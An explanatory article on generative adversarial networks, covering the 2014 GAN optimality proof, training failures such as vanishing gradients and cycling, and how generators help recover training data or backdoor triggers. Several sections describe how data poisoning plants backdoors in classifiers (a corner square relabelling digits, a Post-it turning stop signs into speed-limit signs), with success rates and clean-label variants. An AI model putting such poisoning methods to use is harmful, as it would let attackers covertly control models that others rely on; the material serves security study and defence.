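# Generative adversarial networks and their use in reconstructing inputs and backdoor triggers

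## What are a generator, a discriminator and a backdoor trigger?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce convincing samples of some kind of data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the method. The generator makes the samples, and the discriminator receives a mix of real and generated samples and learns to tell them apart. Security researchers later used generators to recover information hidden in a model that somebody else trained, such as the images it learned from or a backdoor trigger. A backdoor trigger is a secret pattern that makes the model give an answer chosen by an attacker.

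### Neural networks and classifiers

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. One example is a network that reads handwritten digits. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network's input is a list of 784 brightness values. These values pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training changes the parameters but not the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect.

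A classifier is a network whose outputs stand for classes. The digit reader has ten outputs, and its last step scales them into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities and call them confidence scores. An image might get 0.97 for 7, 0.02 for 1 and a total of 0.01 for the other eight digits, so its label is 7. The digit reader has no output for "not a digit", so a photograph of a cat, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, still gets ten scores that add up to one, and one of them may well be high. A high score for a class is therefore weak evidence that the image looks like that class.

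Training starts with random parameters and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training images. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times on small batches of images. The process isn't guaranteed to find the best possible parameters, but it works well in practice. A modest digit classifier with four trainable layers classifies 99.5% of MNIST test images correctly.

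The same calculus works with the parameters frozen. One can calculate how the loss would change if a pixel of the input increased slightly, then adjust the image instead of the network. Most attempts to extract information from a trained model use this method.

Understanding GANs also requires the idea of a probability distribution over images, which assigns every possible image its probability of turning up. If each pixel can take 256 shades, the number of possible 28 by 28 images is nearly 1,900 digits long, and almost all of those images look like static. People writing digits produce a minute fraction of them, some more often than others. Nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits, but a dataset provides a finite number of draws from it. A machine that always drew the same perfect unbarred seven would match this distribution poorly, because people's sevens vary and some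 have a bar.

### The generator and the discriminator

A generator is a network that aims to imitate such a distribution. It takes a latent vector, a list of random numbers usually written *z*, and outputs an image. In the simplest design, the latent vector is the only source of randomness, so the same vector always gives the same image, and new images come from drawing new vectors. A trained generator tends to produce similar images from nearby latent vectors. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one latent vector to another, the output changed gradually from one digit to another.

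The discriminator is a classifier with a single output, the probability that an image came from the real dataset rather than the generator. Training it needs no human labelling, because the source of each image is already known. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator's parameters to better tell real images from generated ones, and the next adjusts the generator's parameters to produce images that the discriminator scores as more likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police trying to detect the fake currency. Competition forces both sides to improve until the fakes pass for genuine.

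The comparison undersells the counterfeiters' position in one respect. A forger learns only whether a note passed. The generator's update uses the discriminator's gradient, which gives, for every pixel of a fake, the direction of change that would have raised its score. On the other hand, the generator never receives a real image at all. Everything that reaches it about the data comes by way of the discriminator, and the discriminator can pass on only what it has extracted from real examples. Take the real examples away and the discriminator has nothing to learn from. (Why this game should end with the generator matching the data is a mathematical question, and it has a fairly clean answer under idealised conditions.)

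### A backdoor in a digit classifier

Suppose an attacker trains the digit classifier for someone else and wants control over it later. She chooses a white square, four pixels by four, in the bottom right corner of the image, and the label 8. She copies some of the training images, adds the square to each copy, changes the copy's label to 8 whatever digit it shows, and mixes the copies in with the original images. Then she trains the classifier in the usual way. The trained classifier labels ordinary digits correctly, but it labels any digit with the white square in the corner as an 8.

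The hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, or trojan. The white square is its *trigger*, and 8 is the *target class*. The doctored images are *poisoned data*. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran almost exactly this attack on MNIST in *Neural Cleanse*, with the same four-by-four square and a random target label. Across their experiments, which also covered traffic signs and faces, 10% to 20% of the training data was poisoned. The digit classifier assigned the target label to 99.90% of images with the square. Its accuracy on clean digits was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a classifier trained the same way on clean data, a gap few buyers would notice.

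The trick takes hold easily because ordinary gradient descent picks up features that are easy to learn and lower the loss. When a 3 carries the square and the label 8, its strokes don't support that label, and thousands of unmarked 3s in the same dataset are labeled 3. Only the square goes with the wrong label, and it looks the same on every copy, so it is far easier to learn than the many shapes of a handwritten 8. Training therefore pushes the model to rely heavily on the trigger, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of such attacks.

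Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They considered a user who sends a network's architecture and training data to an outside company, gets back a set of parameters, and accepts them if accuracy on some held-back images is high enough. The attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first without the user noticing, because the user specified the architecture. They showed that a digit classifier can learn both to classify clean images and to respond to the trigger without any change to its architecture. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. A longer journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports error rates on clean images between 0.45% and 0.67%, close to the 0.5% of a network without the backdoor. In the attacker's least successful case, the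 network classified 1s with the trigger as 5s 99.91% of the time.

Testing on held-back images cannot catch the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in MNIST images, to make sure no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

The same paper also tested a more realistic task than recognizing digits, detecting American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the backdoored detector classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. More worrying for anyone who downloads models, the backdoor partly survived when they retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs. The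 retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while a counterpart without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points on marked signs.

### Measuring the attack, and its variants

The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines it this way, excluding images that already belong to the target class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that only some papers make this exclusion, and the choice matters more for weak triggers than for strong ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each digit, an accurate classifier that ignored the white square would still assign about 10% of the marked images to class 8, because about 10% of them are 8s. Excluding the 8s lowers the figure to nearly zero. The other number to report is accuracy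 on clean inputs, since a backdoor that ruined it would be easy to notice.

The white square that makes the model read every digit as an 8 is the simplest kind of attack. *DeBackdoor* separates it from source-specific attacks, where the trigger works only on inputs from one chosen class, and from attacks that send each class to a different target. Gu and colleagues also tested the last kind, making the model read each digit as the next one up, with an average error of 0.56% on the marked images. In a text model, the trigger can be a phrase. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists attacks on image models where the trigger changes with the content of each image, so there is no single pattern to find.

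The labels do not have to be wrong either. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the original labels in place, so a person checking the dataset finds no mislabelled image. The white square was so easy to learn because the digit contradicted its label. With correct labels, the attacker has to find another way to make the model rely on the trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe one method that first distorts images of the target class towards other classes, in some versions using a GAN. This makes the digit harder to learn from, so the trigger is again the easier feature.

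A backdoor also differs from an *adversarial example*, a slight alteration of one input that makes a classifier get it wrong even if nobody has tampered with the model. The distinction is less clear for *universal adversarial perturbations*, single patterns that cause errors on most inputs of a model without any backdoor. From the outside, such a pattern behaves much like a trigger, although Goldblum and colleagues judge these perturbations less effective than planted triggers.

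### What an inspector can see

What a person can learn about a classifier depends on their access to it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes three levels of access for attackers, which also apply to someone inspecting a suspect classifier. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and see the outputs, with little or no other knowledge. Gray-box access covers everything in between, such as having the parameters but not the training data.

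By that scale, most inspectors of downloaded models are gray-box. Backdoor researchers tend to use "white-box" more loosely, for any inspector who has the parameters. This distinction is the one that matters for generators, because an inspector with the parameters can compute gradients through the classifier and use them to improve a candidate image or pattern. Without the parameters, the inspector has to estimate the same information from queries, which is slow if the system returns confidence scores and even slower if it returns only a label.

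### Two things to reconstruct

Researchers have used generators for two kinds of reconstruction. In the first, someone who holds a classifier, or can query one, wants to recover its training data. NIST calls this data reconstruction and defines it as inferring the content or features of training data. The version most relevant to GANs is *model inversion*, which produces inputs typical of the model's training data, such as a face that a face classifier assigns to a particular person. Here the person doing the reconstruction is usually the attacker, and the harm is to privacy.

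In the second kind, *trigger recovery*, the defender does the reconstruction. She has a suspect classifier and wants to find a pattern that acts as its trigger, if it has one. Wang and colleagues assume that she has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run tests.

Both problems start from a trained classifier and end with an image, but they differ in what examples are available. Someone who wants to reconstruct the faces used to train a face classifier does not have those faces, but can easily get pictures of other people's. A discriminator can learn from these pictures what a face looks like, and a generator trained against it will produce faces rather than static. The inspector has no similar collection of example triggers. Her clean images only show what digits look like. The poisoned images would have shown her the white square immediately,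 but the attacker kept them and handed over only the classifier's parameters.

Training a discriminator on triggers collected from other people's attacks would help her very little. Handwritten digits have a distribution because people write them in similar ways, but triggers are whatever an attacker chooses. Gu and colleagues alone used a single pixel, a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. A four-by-four patch with 256 shades of grey can take more than 10<sup>38</sup> forms, even at a fixed position in the image.

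So the inspector needs something other than a discriminator trained on real triggers to guide her search. The obvious choice is the suspect classifier. She can put a candidate pattern on her clean images, see how many of them change to the label 8, and, if she has the classifier's parameters, compute which changes to the pattern would increase that number. This tests whether a pattern works, but doesn't establish that it is the one the attacker planted.

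## Why should the game make the generator match the data?

When real examples are available, a generator can learn a whole distribution by training against a discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the generator's only optimal strategy in their game is to reproduce the data distribution exactly. The proof is short and needs little more than school calculus, but no real GAN meets its conditions.

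### The value function

A single number, the value *V*, scores the game. Write *D*(*x*) for the discriminator's output on an image *x*, and *G*(*z*) for the image that the generator makes from a latent vector *z*. Then

*V*(*D*, *G*) = E<sub>real *x*</sub>[log *D*(*x*)] + E<sub>random *z*</sub>[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E means an average, and the logarithms are natural. *D*(*x*) is the probability the discriminator assigns to image *x* being real, and 1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)) is the probability it assigns to a generated image being generated. So *V* adds up the average log-probability of the right answer on the two kinds of image. It is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the discriminator is always right and always certain. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A real image scored at 0.99 contributes −0.01, while one scored at 0.01 contributes −4.6.

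Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the generator to lower it, which is why people call this a minimax game. Goodfellow (2016) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator's loss is the standard one for a two-class classifier. The generator affects only the second term of *V*, since it has no influence on the real images.

A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image, and so has learned nothing, scores log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.386.

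### The training algorithm

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the game into a procedure, their Algorithm 1. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and run the generator on them. Draw a batch of real images of the same size.
2. Calculate the average value on the two batches, and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat these two steps until the discriminator has had *k* updates.
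4. Draw a fresh batch of latent vectors. With the discriminator frozen, move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))).

(In practice most people replace the loss in this step with a close relative that gives stronger gradients early in training.)

A large *k* can help because a better discriminator gives the generator better directions, but training the discriminator to completion in every round would take far too much computation. On a finite dataset, it would also overfit, learning the particular training images rather than what they have in common. Goodfellow and colleagues used *k* = 1, which takes the least computation, and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its best. Two years later, Goodfellow still preferred one step for each network, though he noted that many researchers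 recommended more steps for one of them.

### The best possible discriminator

To see what the game rewards, freeze the generator and work out the best discriminator against it. The generator's images have a distribution of their own, *p*<sub>g</sub>, which gives each image *x* the probability that a random latent vector produces it. Real images follow *p*<sub>data</sub>. The contribution of one particular image *x* to the value is then

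*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*))

Suppose the discriminator has unlimited capacity, so that its output on one image places no constraint on its output on any other. The best *D*(*x*) is then the one that maximises this expression, taken separately for each image. The derivative with respect to *D*(*x*) is *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*)/*D*(*x*) − *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*)/(1 − *D*(*x*)). Setting it to zero and solving gives

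*D*\*(*x*) = *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*))

This matches common sense. If half the images in a pile are real and half are generated, *D*\*(*x*) is the probability that a copy of *x* from the pile is real.

The formula also shows what only the discriminator contributes. The generator and the dataset supply samples without their probabilities, but Chen (2026) stresses in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that the best discriminator still reflects the ratio of *p*<sub>data</sub> to *p*<sub>g</sub> at every image. Goodfellow regards estimating this ratio through ordinary classifier training as the key approximation in a GAN. The estimate can therefore go wrong as any classifier can, by overfitting or underfitting.

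Suppose a dataset contains only two images, a plain 7 and a barred 7, each making up half of the data. The generator draws both perfectly but produces the plain one 90% of the time. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.357 for the plain 7 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.833 for the barred one. The plain 7 scores badly because the generator produces it too often, even though it is drawn perfectly.

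### What the generator is minimising

Now put *D*\* back into the value function. The result depends on the generator alone, and Goodfellow and colleagues call it *C*(*G*):

*C*(*G*) = E<sub>real *x*</sub>[log (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*)))] + E<sub>generated *x*</sub>[log (*p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*)))]

For the two sevens, this comes to 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167, or about −1.183. A discriminator that has learned nothing gets −1.386, so the best discriminator gains about 0.203 from the generator's bias towards plain sevens.

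The gain has a precise meaning, which requires a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

The sum runs over all possible images (for continuous data it becomes an integral). It is the average, over draws from *p*, of the log of how many times more probable the draw is under *p* than under *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, it is 0.511 from the data to the generator and 0.368 from the generator to the data. It becomes infinite if *q* gives zero probability to something that *p* produces.

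The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, removes both problems by comparing each distribution with the even mixture of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JSD(*p* ‖ *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the JSD. The mixture gives every image at least half the probability that *p* or *q* gives it, so neither ratio can exceed 2 and the JSD can't exceed log 2, about 0.693.

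The last step of algebra is to notice this mixture inside *C*(*G*). The denominator *p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>g</sub> is twice *m*. Each of the two terms therefore splits into −log 2 and a KL divergence from the mixture, which gives

*C*(*G*) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(*p*<sub>data</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>g</sub>)

In the example, the mixture is 70% plain sevens and 30% barred ones. The KL divergence from this mixture is 0.087 for the data and 0.116 for the generator, so the JSD is their average, 0.102. The discriminator's gain of 0.203 is twice the JSD before rounding.

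The main theorem is that the generator minimizes *C*(*G*) only by matching the data exactly. The JSD is never negative, so *C*(*G*) can't fall below −log 4. It reaches −log 4 only when the JSD is zero, which requires both distributions to equal their mixture and therefore each other. *D*\* is then 0.5 for every image, so even the best discriminator can only guess.

The proportions matter here as much as the drawing. The next table gives the same quantities for other mixtures of the two sevens.

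| Generator's share of plain sevens | Best discriminator on plain / barred | JSD | *C*(*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.357 / 0.833 | 0.102 | −1.183 |
| 80% | 0.385 / 0.714 | 0.051 | −1.285 |
| 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | −1.386 |
| 0% | 1 / 0.333 | 0.216 | −0.955 |

### Does training get there?

The argument so far identifies the best generator but doesn't establish that training finds it. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this in their Proposition 2. With the discriminator fixed, the value is a linear function of the generator's probabilities. *C*(*G*) is the maximum of these linear functions at every point, so it is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. At the current generator, the linear function for the best discriminator has the same slope as *C*(*G*). So if one repeatedly finds the best discriminator and then moves the generator's distribution slightly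 downhill, that distribution converges to the data distribution.

It matters that the generator changes only slightly at each step. Suppose the generator makes 90% plain sevens and the discriminator is frozen at 0.357 for plain sevens and 0.833 for barred ones. A plain seven then contributes log 0.643 = −0.442 to the generator's term, and a barred one contributes log 0.167 = −1.792. Lower is better for the generator, so its best response is to make only barred sevens. But that worsens *C*(*G*) from −1.183 to −0.955. Once the discriminator catches up, the generator's best response is to make only plain sevens, so a generator that took the full step every time would swing back and forth forever. Moving only from 90% to 80% plain sevens improves *C*(*G*) to −1.285. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could make it turn many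 latent vectors into the same image, an early description of mode collapse.

Small steps are easy to arrange, but the proposition's other conditions are hard to meet. It assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and updates to the distribution *p*<sub>g</sub> itself. With *k* = 1, the discriminator is at best near its optimum. Training also changes *p*<sub>g</sub> only indirectly, by changing the generator's parameters.

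This change removes the bowl shape. Suppose a generator has only one weight, and any small change to its current value would raise the share of plain sevens above 90%. Gradient descent stops there, even if some distant value of the weight would give exactly 50%. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that neural networks introduce such stopping points, but defended using them because they perform well in practice. In 2016, Goodfellow wrote that the convergence results "depend on convexity" and do not apply to updates of the parameters. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, makes the same point and adds that alternating gradient steps in such a game can cycle.

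*GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (Huang and Zhang, 2022) locates the trouble more exactly. It first describes a continuous path through the space of distributions along which the JSD never rises, and proves that this path leads to the data distribution. (The proof requires the data distribution to give every possible point some probability, which is doubtful for handwritten digits.) It then shows that the generator's update in the 2014 algorithm is equivalent to two operations. The first moves each generated sample a short way along the path, in a direction that the discriminator supplies. The second adjusts the generator's parameters so that each latent vector produces something closer to its moved sample. This fitting can stop partway, and the resulting distribution may then lie off the path. Matching every sample to its own target is also stricter than necessary, because only the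 distribution of the whole set has to be right.

Limited capacity causes a different problem, which perfect optimisation wouldn't cure. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single round cluster to data from several overlapping clusters, which it was too simple to match. When they minimised the JSD, the model fitted one part of the data and left out the rest. When they minimised the KL divergence from the data to the model, it covered all the data, but also regions where there was none. So if a generator cannot match the data, minimising the JSD may favour one that leaves some of it out. Theis and colleagues add that the quantity a GAN minimises in practice can be very different from the JSD.

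Unlimited capacity is also undesirable. In practice, *p*<sub>data</sub> is a finite training set, and the perfect generator for that set would reproduce the training images, each equally often, and never draw a new digit. A GAN is useful only if its networks are too limited, or its training too short, to reach the optimum that the theorem describes.

Later theorems relax some of these conditions. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) gives convergence results for parameter updates in a variant of the game that compares the discriminator's scores on real and generated images. It assumes that some setting of the generator's parameters produces the true data distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a mixture of a moderate number of generators is enough to defeat all discriminators of limited complexity, and that one large network can imitate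 the mixture. The result does not establish whether gradient training finds that network, or whether the network covers every kind of image in the data. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a convergence theorem that accounts for finite samples, but a supporting lemma assumes exact minimisation on those samples.

Across these results, the theorems about what the best generator is are generally much stronger than those about whether training reaches it. The 2014 proof convincingly shows what the game rewards, but it doesn't explain why any particular GAN works, which requires looking at experiments.

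### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then wanted to measure how much probability each generator gave to test images not used in training. They could not compute this directly from the generator, so they estimated it with a Parzen window. This method places a small bell-shaped bump of probability on each of many generated images, adds the bumps together, and measures how much probability the total gives to the test images. Higher scores are better.

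On MNIST, the GAN scored 225 ± 2, and the next-best model, a deep generative stochastic network, scored 214 ± 1.1. On the faces, the GAN scored 2057 ± 26, below a stacked contractive autoencoder's 2110 ± 50, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could easily be due to chance. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the measure has "somewhat high variance" and performs badly in high dimensions, but said they knew of no better one.

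The warning was, if anything, too mild. Theis and colleagues ran the same test on real MNIST digits, which scored 243. A crude model built with k-means, which sorts images into groups and averages each group, scored 313. Since a crude model can outscore real data on this measure, an 11-point lead over a rival is almost no evidence that a model is better. Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally avoid the measure.

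The 2014 paper displayed random samples from the generator, not hand-picked ones, and claimed only that they were at least competitive with those of the better existing models. Next to some of them it printed the closest training image, as evidence that the generator had not simply memorised the data. But this check can miss memorised images. When Theis and colleagues shifted a training photograph by two pixels, a barely visible change, its nearest neighbour in the training set could already be a different picture, so a generator that stored slightly shifted copies could pass. The early experiments showed that a GAN could produce recognisable digits and faces, which was an achievement in 2014, but they didn't show that its distribution matched the data, which is the theorem's conclusion.

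### Conditional GANs

A GAN trained on MNIST produces digits, but the user can't ask it for a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a remedy in a sentence about future work, which was to give both networks an extra input. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, tried it the same year. Their generator takes a latent vector and a label *y*, and their discriminator takes an image and a label. The value function keeps its form:

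*V*(*D*, *G*) = E<sub>real *x*</sub>[log *D*(*x* | *y*)] + E<sub>random *z*</sub>[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z* | *y*)))]

Both networks need the label. If only the generator received it, a well-drawn 3 would score just as well when the label was 7, so training would not stop the generator from ignoring the label. When the discriminator also receives the label, it can easily reject a 3 labelled 7, because the real data contains no such pair. The proof then applies to each label separately. If each label is as common among generated images as among real ones, the best generator matches the real 7s when the label is 7, and likewise for every other label.

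For MNIST, Mirza and Osindero gave the generator a latent vector of 100 random numbers and a label written as ten numbers, with a 1 in the chosen digit's position and 0 elsewhere. The generator processed the two separately before combining them in a shared layer, then output 784 pixel values. Their figure has one row of digits for each label. The Parzen score was 132 ± 1.8, far below the 225 of the GAN without labels. Mirza and Osindero presented the result as a proof of concept and expected better tuning to close the gap. Given what k-means scored on the same test, the low score is weak evidence against the idea. DeepInspect, a method for finding backdoors, later used a conditional generator to produce candidate triggers for whichever target class the inspector names.

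The extra input can be an image instead of a class. In a second experiment, Mirza and Osindero conditioned on photographs from Flickr, and the generator produced tags instead of images. A separate, pretrained network summarised each photograph as 4,096 numbers, and the generator turned this summary and random noise into a list of numbers representing a word. They drew 100 such lists for each photograph, found the 20 closest words to each list, and kept the ten words that came up most often. For a photograph its owner had tagged "food, raspberry, delicious, homemade", the results included "chicken", "cream", "cookie" and "house made".

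## Why does training so often fail?

GAN training can fail even with large networks and plenty of data. The generator's gradient can vanish, becoming too small to learn from. The two networks can circle the solution without settling on it. The generator can also fall into mode collapse, where it makes only a few kinds of image whatever latent vector it is given. These failures often occur together, but they have different causes, and only the circling requires both networks to keep changing.

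### Vanishing gradients

At the start of training, the generator's images are little better than static, and the discriminator soon rejects them with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the generator's loss, the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), then becomes almost flat. In its last step, the discriminator computes a number *a*, the logit, and converts it to a probability, *D* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>). The slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to the logit is −*D*, so a fake that scores near zero contributes almost nothing to the gradient, although it is the kind of image that most needs to change.

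"Generative Adversarial Nets" suggested that the generator minimise −log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, whose slope with respect to the discriminator's pre-sigmoid score is −(1 − *D*). Both losses fall as the score rises, and the game has the same solution under either, but the new loss is steepest when *D* is near 0, where the original is almost flat. Researchers call the original loss saturating and the alternative non-saturating.

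| Logit | *D* | Size of slope, log(1 − *D*) | Size of slope, −log *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |

At a logit of −10, the original loss has a slope of about 0.00005, while the alternative has a slope of about 1. *VEEGAN* (2017) compared several GAN variants on the same data and used the alternative loss for every method except its own, because the original loss gave the generators too weak a learning signal.

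A steep loss helps little, however, if the logit hardly changes from one image to the next. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed how this can happen in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generator with 100 latent numbers can reach at most a 100-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of MNIST-sized images. They argued that real images also lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Two such surfaces almost never share more than a negligible part, much as two curves on a page usually cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can therefore separate nearly all real images from generated ones, and its output can be constant in a small neighbourhood of each image. Its gradient there is zero, so the generator cannot learn from it how to change its images.

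The JSD, which the 2014 theorem uses to measure the generator's distance from the data, doesn't help here either. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) gives an example in which the real data fill a vertical line segment and the generator produces the same segment shifted sideways by θ. The JSD is log 2, its maximum, whether the shift is 1 or 0.001, and it drops to zero only when the shift is exactly zero. Since *C*(*G*) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD, the value against the best discriminator also stays at its maximum, zero, as the generator improves by moving its segment closer, and changes only when the two segments coincide.

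No trained discriminator is perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also analyzed nearly perfect ones. If the discriminator's outputs and slopes are within ε of a perfect one's, the generator's gradient under the saturating loss is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. The gradient therefore approaches zero as ε does.

They tested this on a DCGAN, a convolutional design that most GANs of the time followed at least loosely. They trained one for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates. Its error fell towards zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. In what they called the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of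 magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. Few people train a discriminator for that long between generator updates, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens when the discriminator gets far ahead than of what happens in a typical run.

### Does the alternative loss solve the problem?

Arjovsky and Bottou had two objections to −log *D*. The first concerns what it optimises. They proved that, against the best discriminator, a small step on this loss reduces

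KL(*p*<sub>g</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>data</sub>) − 2 · JSD(*p*<sub>g</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>data</sub>)

The minus sign rewards the generator for increasing the JSD. This weakens the correction of overproduced images but can't reverse it, because for the best discriminator, −log *D*\* equals log(1 + *p*<sub>g</sub>/*p*<sub>data</sub>), which is largest for those images. In the example of the two sevens, when a generator makes 90% plain sevens and the data are half plain and half barred, the KL term alone rises by 2.197 per unit of extra probability on plain sevens. The JSD term subtracts 1.350 and leaves 0.847, so the loss still falls when the generator makes fewer plain sevens, but less steeply.

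The direction of the KL term is more worrying. For a generator that draws only plain sevens, KL(*p*<sub>g</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>data</sub>) is log 2, about 0.693, while KL(*p*<sub>data</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>g</sub>) is infinite. The alternative loss uses the first direction, so it penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones lightly. Arjovsky and Bottou thought this explained why GANs make sharp images but leave out parts of the data. However, their derivation assumes that both distributions have densities spread over the whole image space, which they reject in the first half of their paper.

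Their second objection is that the updates become erratic. The gradient of −log *D* is the discriminator's slope divided by its output. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are almost zero on generated images, so small errors in either can dominate the result. If the two errors are independent Gaussian noise, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. They conceded that independence is too strong an assumption and tested the DCGAN again. As the new discriminator trained, the gradients grew larger and noisier, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Updates based on these gradients made the images noticeably worse.

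Goodfellow had recommended nearly the opposite in 2016. He thought it fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, because only an optimal discriminator correctly estimates the ratio of *p*<sub>data</sub> to *p*<sub>g</sub>, and he preferred changing the loss to weakening the discriminator. The DCGAN experiment is evidence against following that advice to its limit. But Barnett cites a later comparison in which GANs with the alternative loss were easier to train than their main rival and made images about as good. The alternative loss seems to fix the flat loss at the start of training well, as long as the discriminator is not trained to optimality.

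### Cycling

A generator can fail to converge even when it has a useful gradient. When gradient descent trains a single network, small enough steps lower its one loss. A GAN is a game between two networks, and each network's step changes the other's loss. Goodfellow illustrates this problem with the game *V* = *xy*, in which one player adjusts *x* to lower *V* and the other adjusts *y* to raise it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only its own variable.

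Suppose both players take gradient steps at the same time, with learning rate η:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* − η*y*
*y*<sub>new</sub> = *y* + η*x*

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). *x* is heading for zero, but *y* is leaving it. The squared distance from the solution after a step is

(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²)

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 100 steps, the pair has gone round the solution about one and a half times and is 1.64 times as far away as at the start. Smaller steps only slow this down. With η = 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to go equally far round, and the distance grows by 5%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair goes round a circle forever.

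The 2014 algorithm updates the networks in turn, which helps a little. If *y*'s step uses the new value of *x*, the pair stays on an ellipse around the solution instead of drifting away, but it still doesn't converge.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a GAN that behaves this way, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, which it always outputs. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and scores a sample by multiplying it by ψ, where a higher score means the sample is more likely to be fake. The value of the game is *V* = *f*(ψθ) + *f*(0), for some increasing function *f*. Choosing *f*(*t*) = *t* gives *V* = *xy*, with θ for *x* and ψ for *y*, and *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>) gives the original GAN loss.

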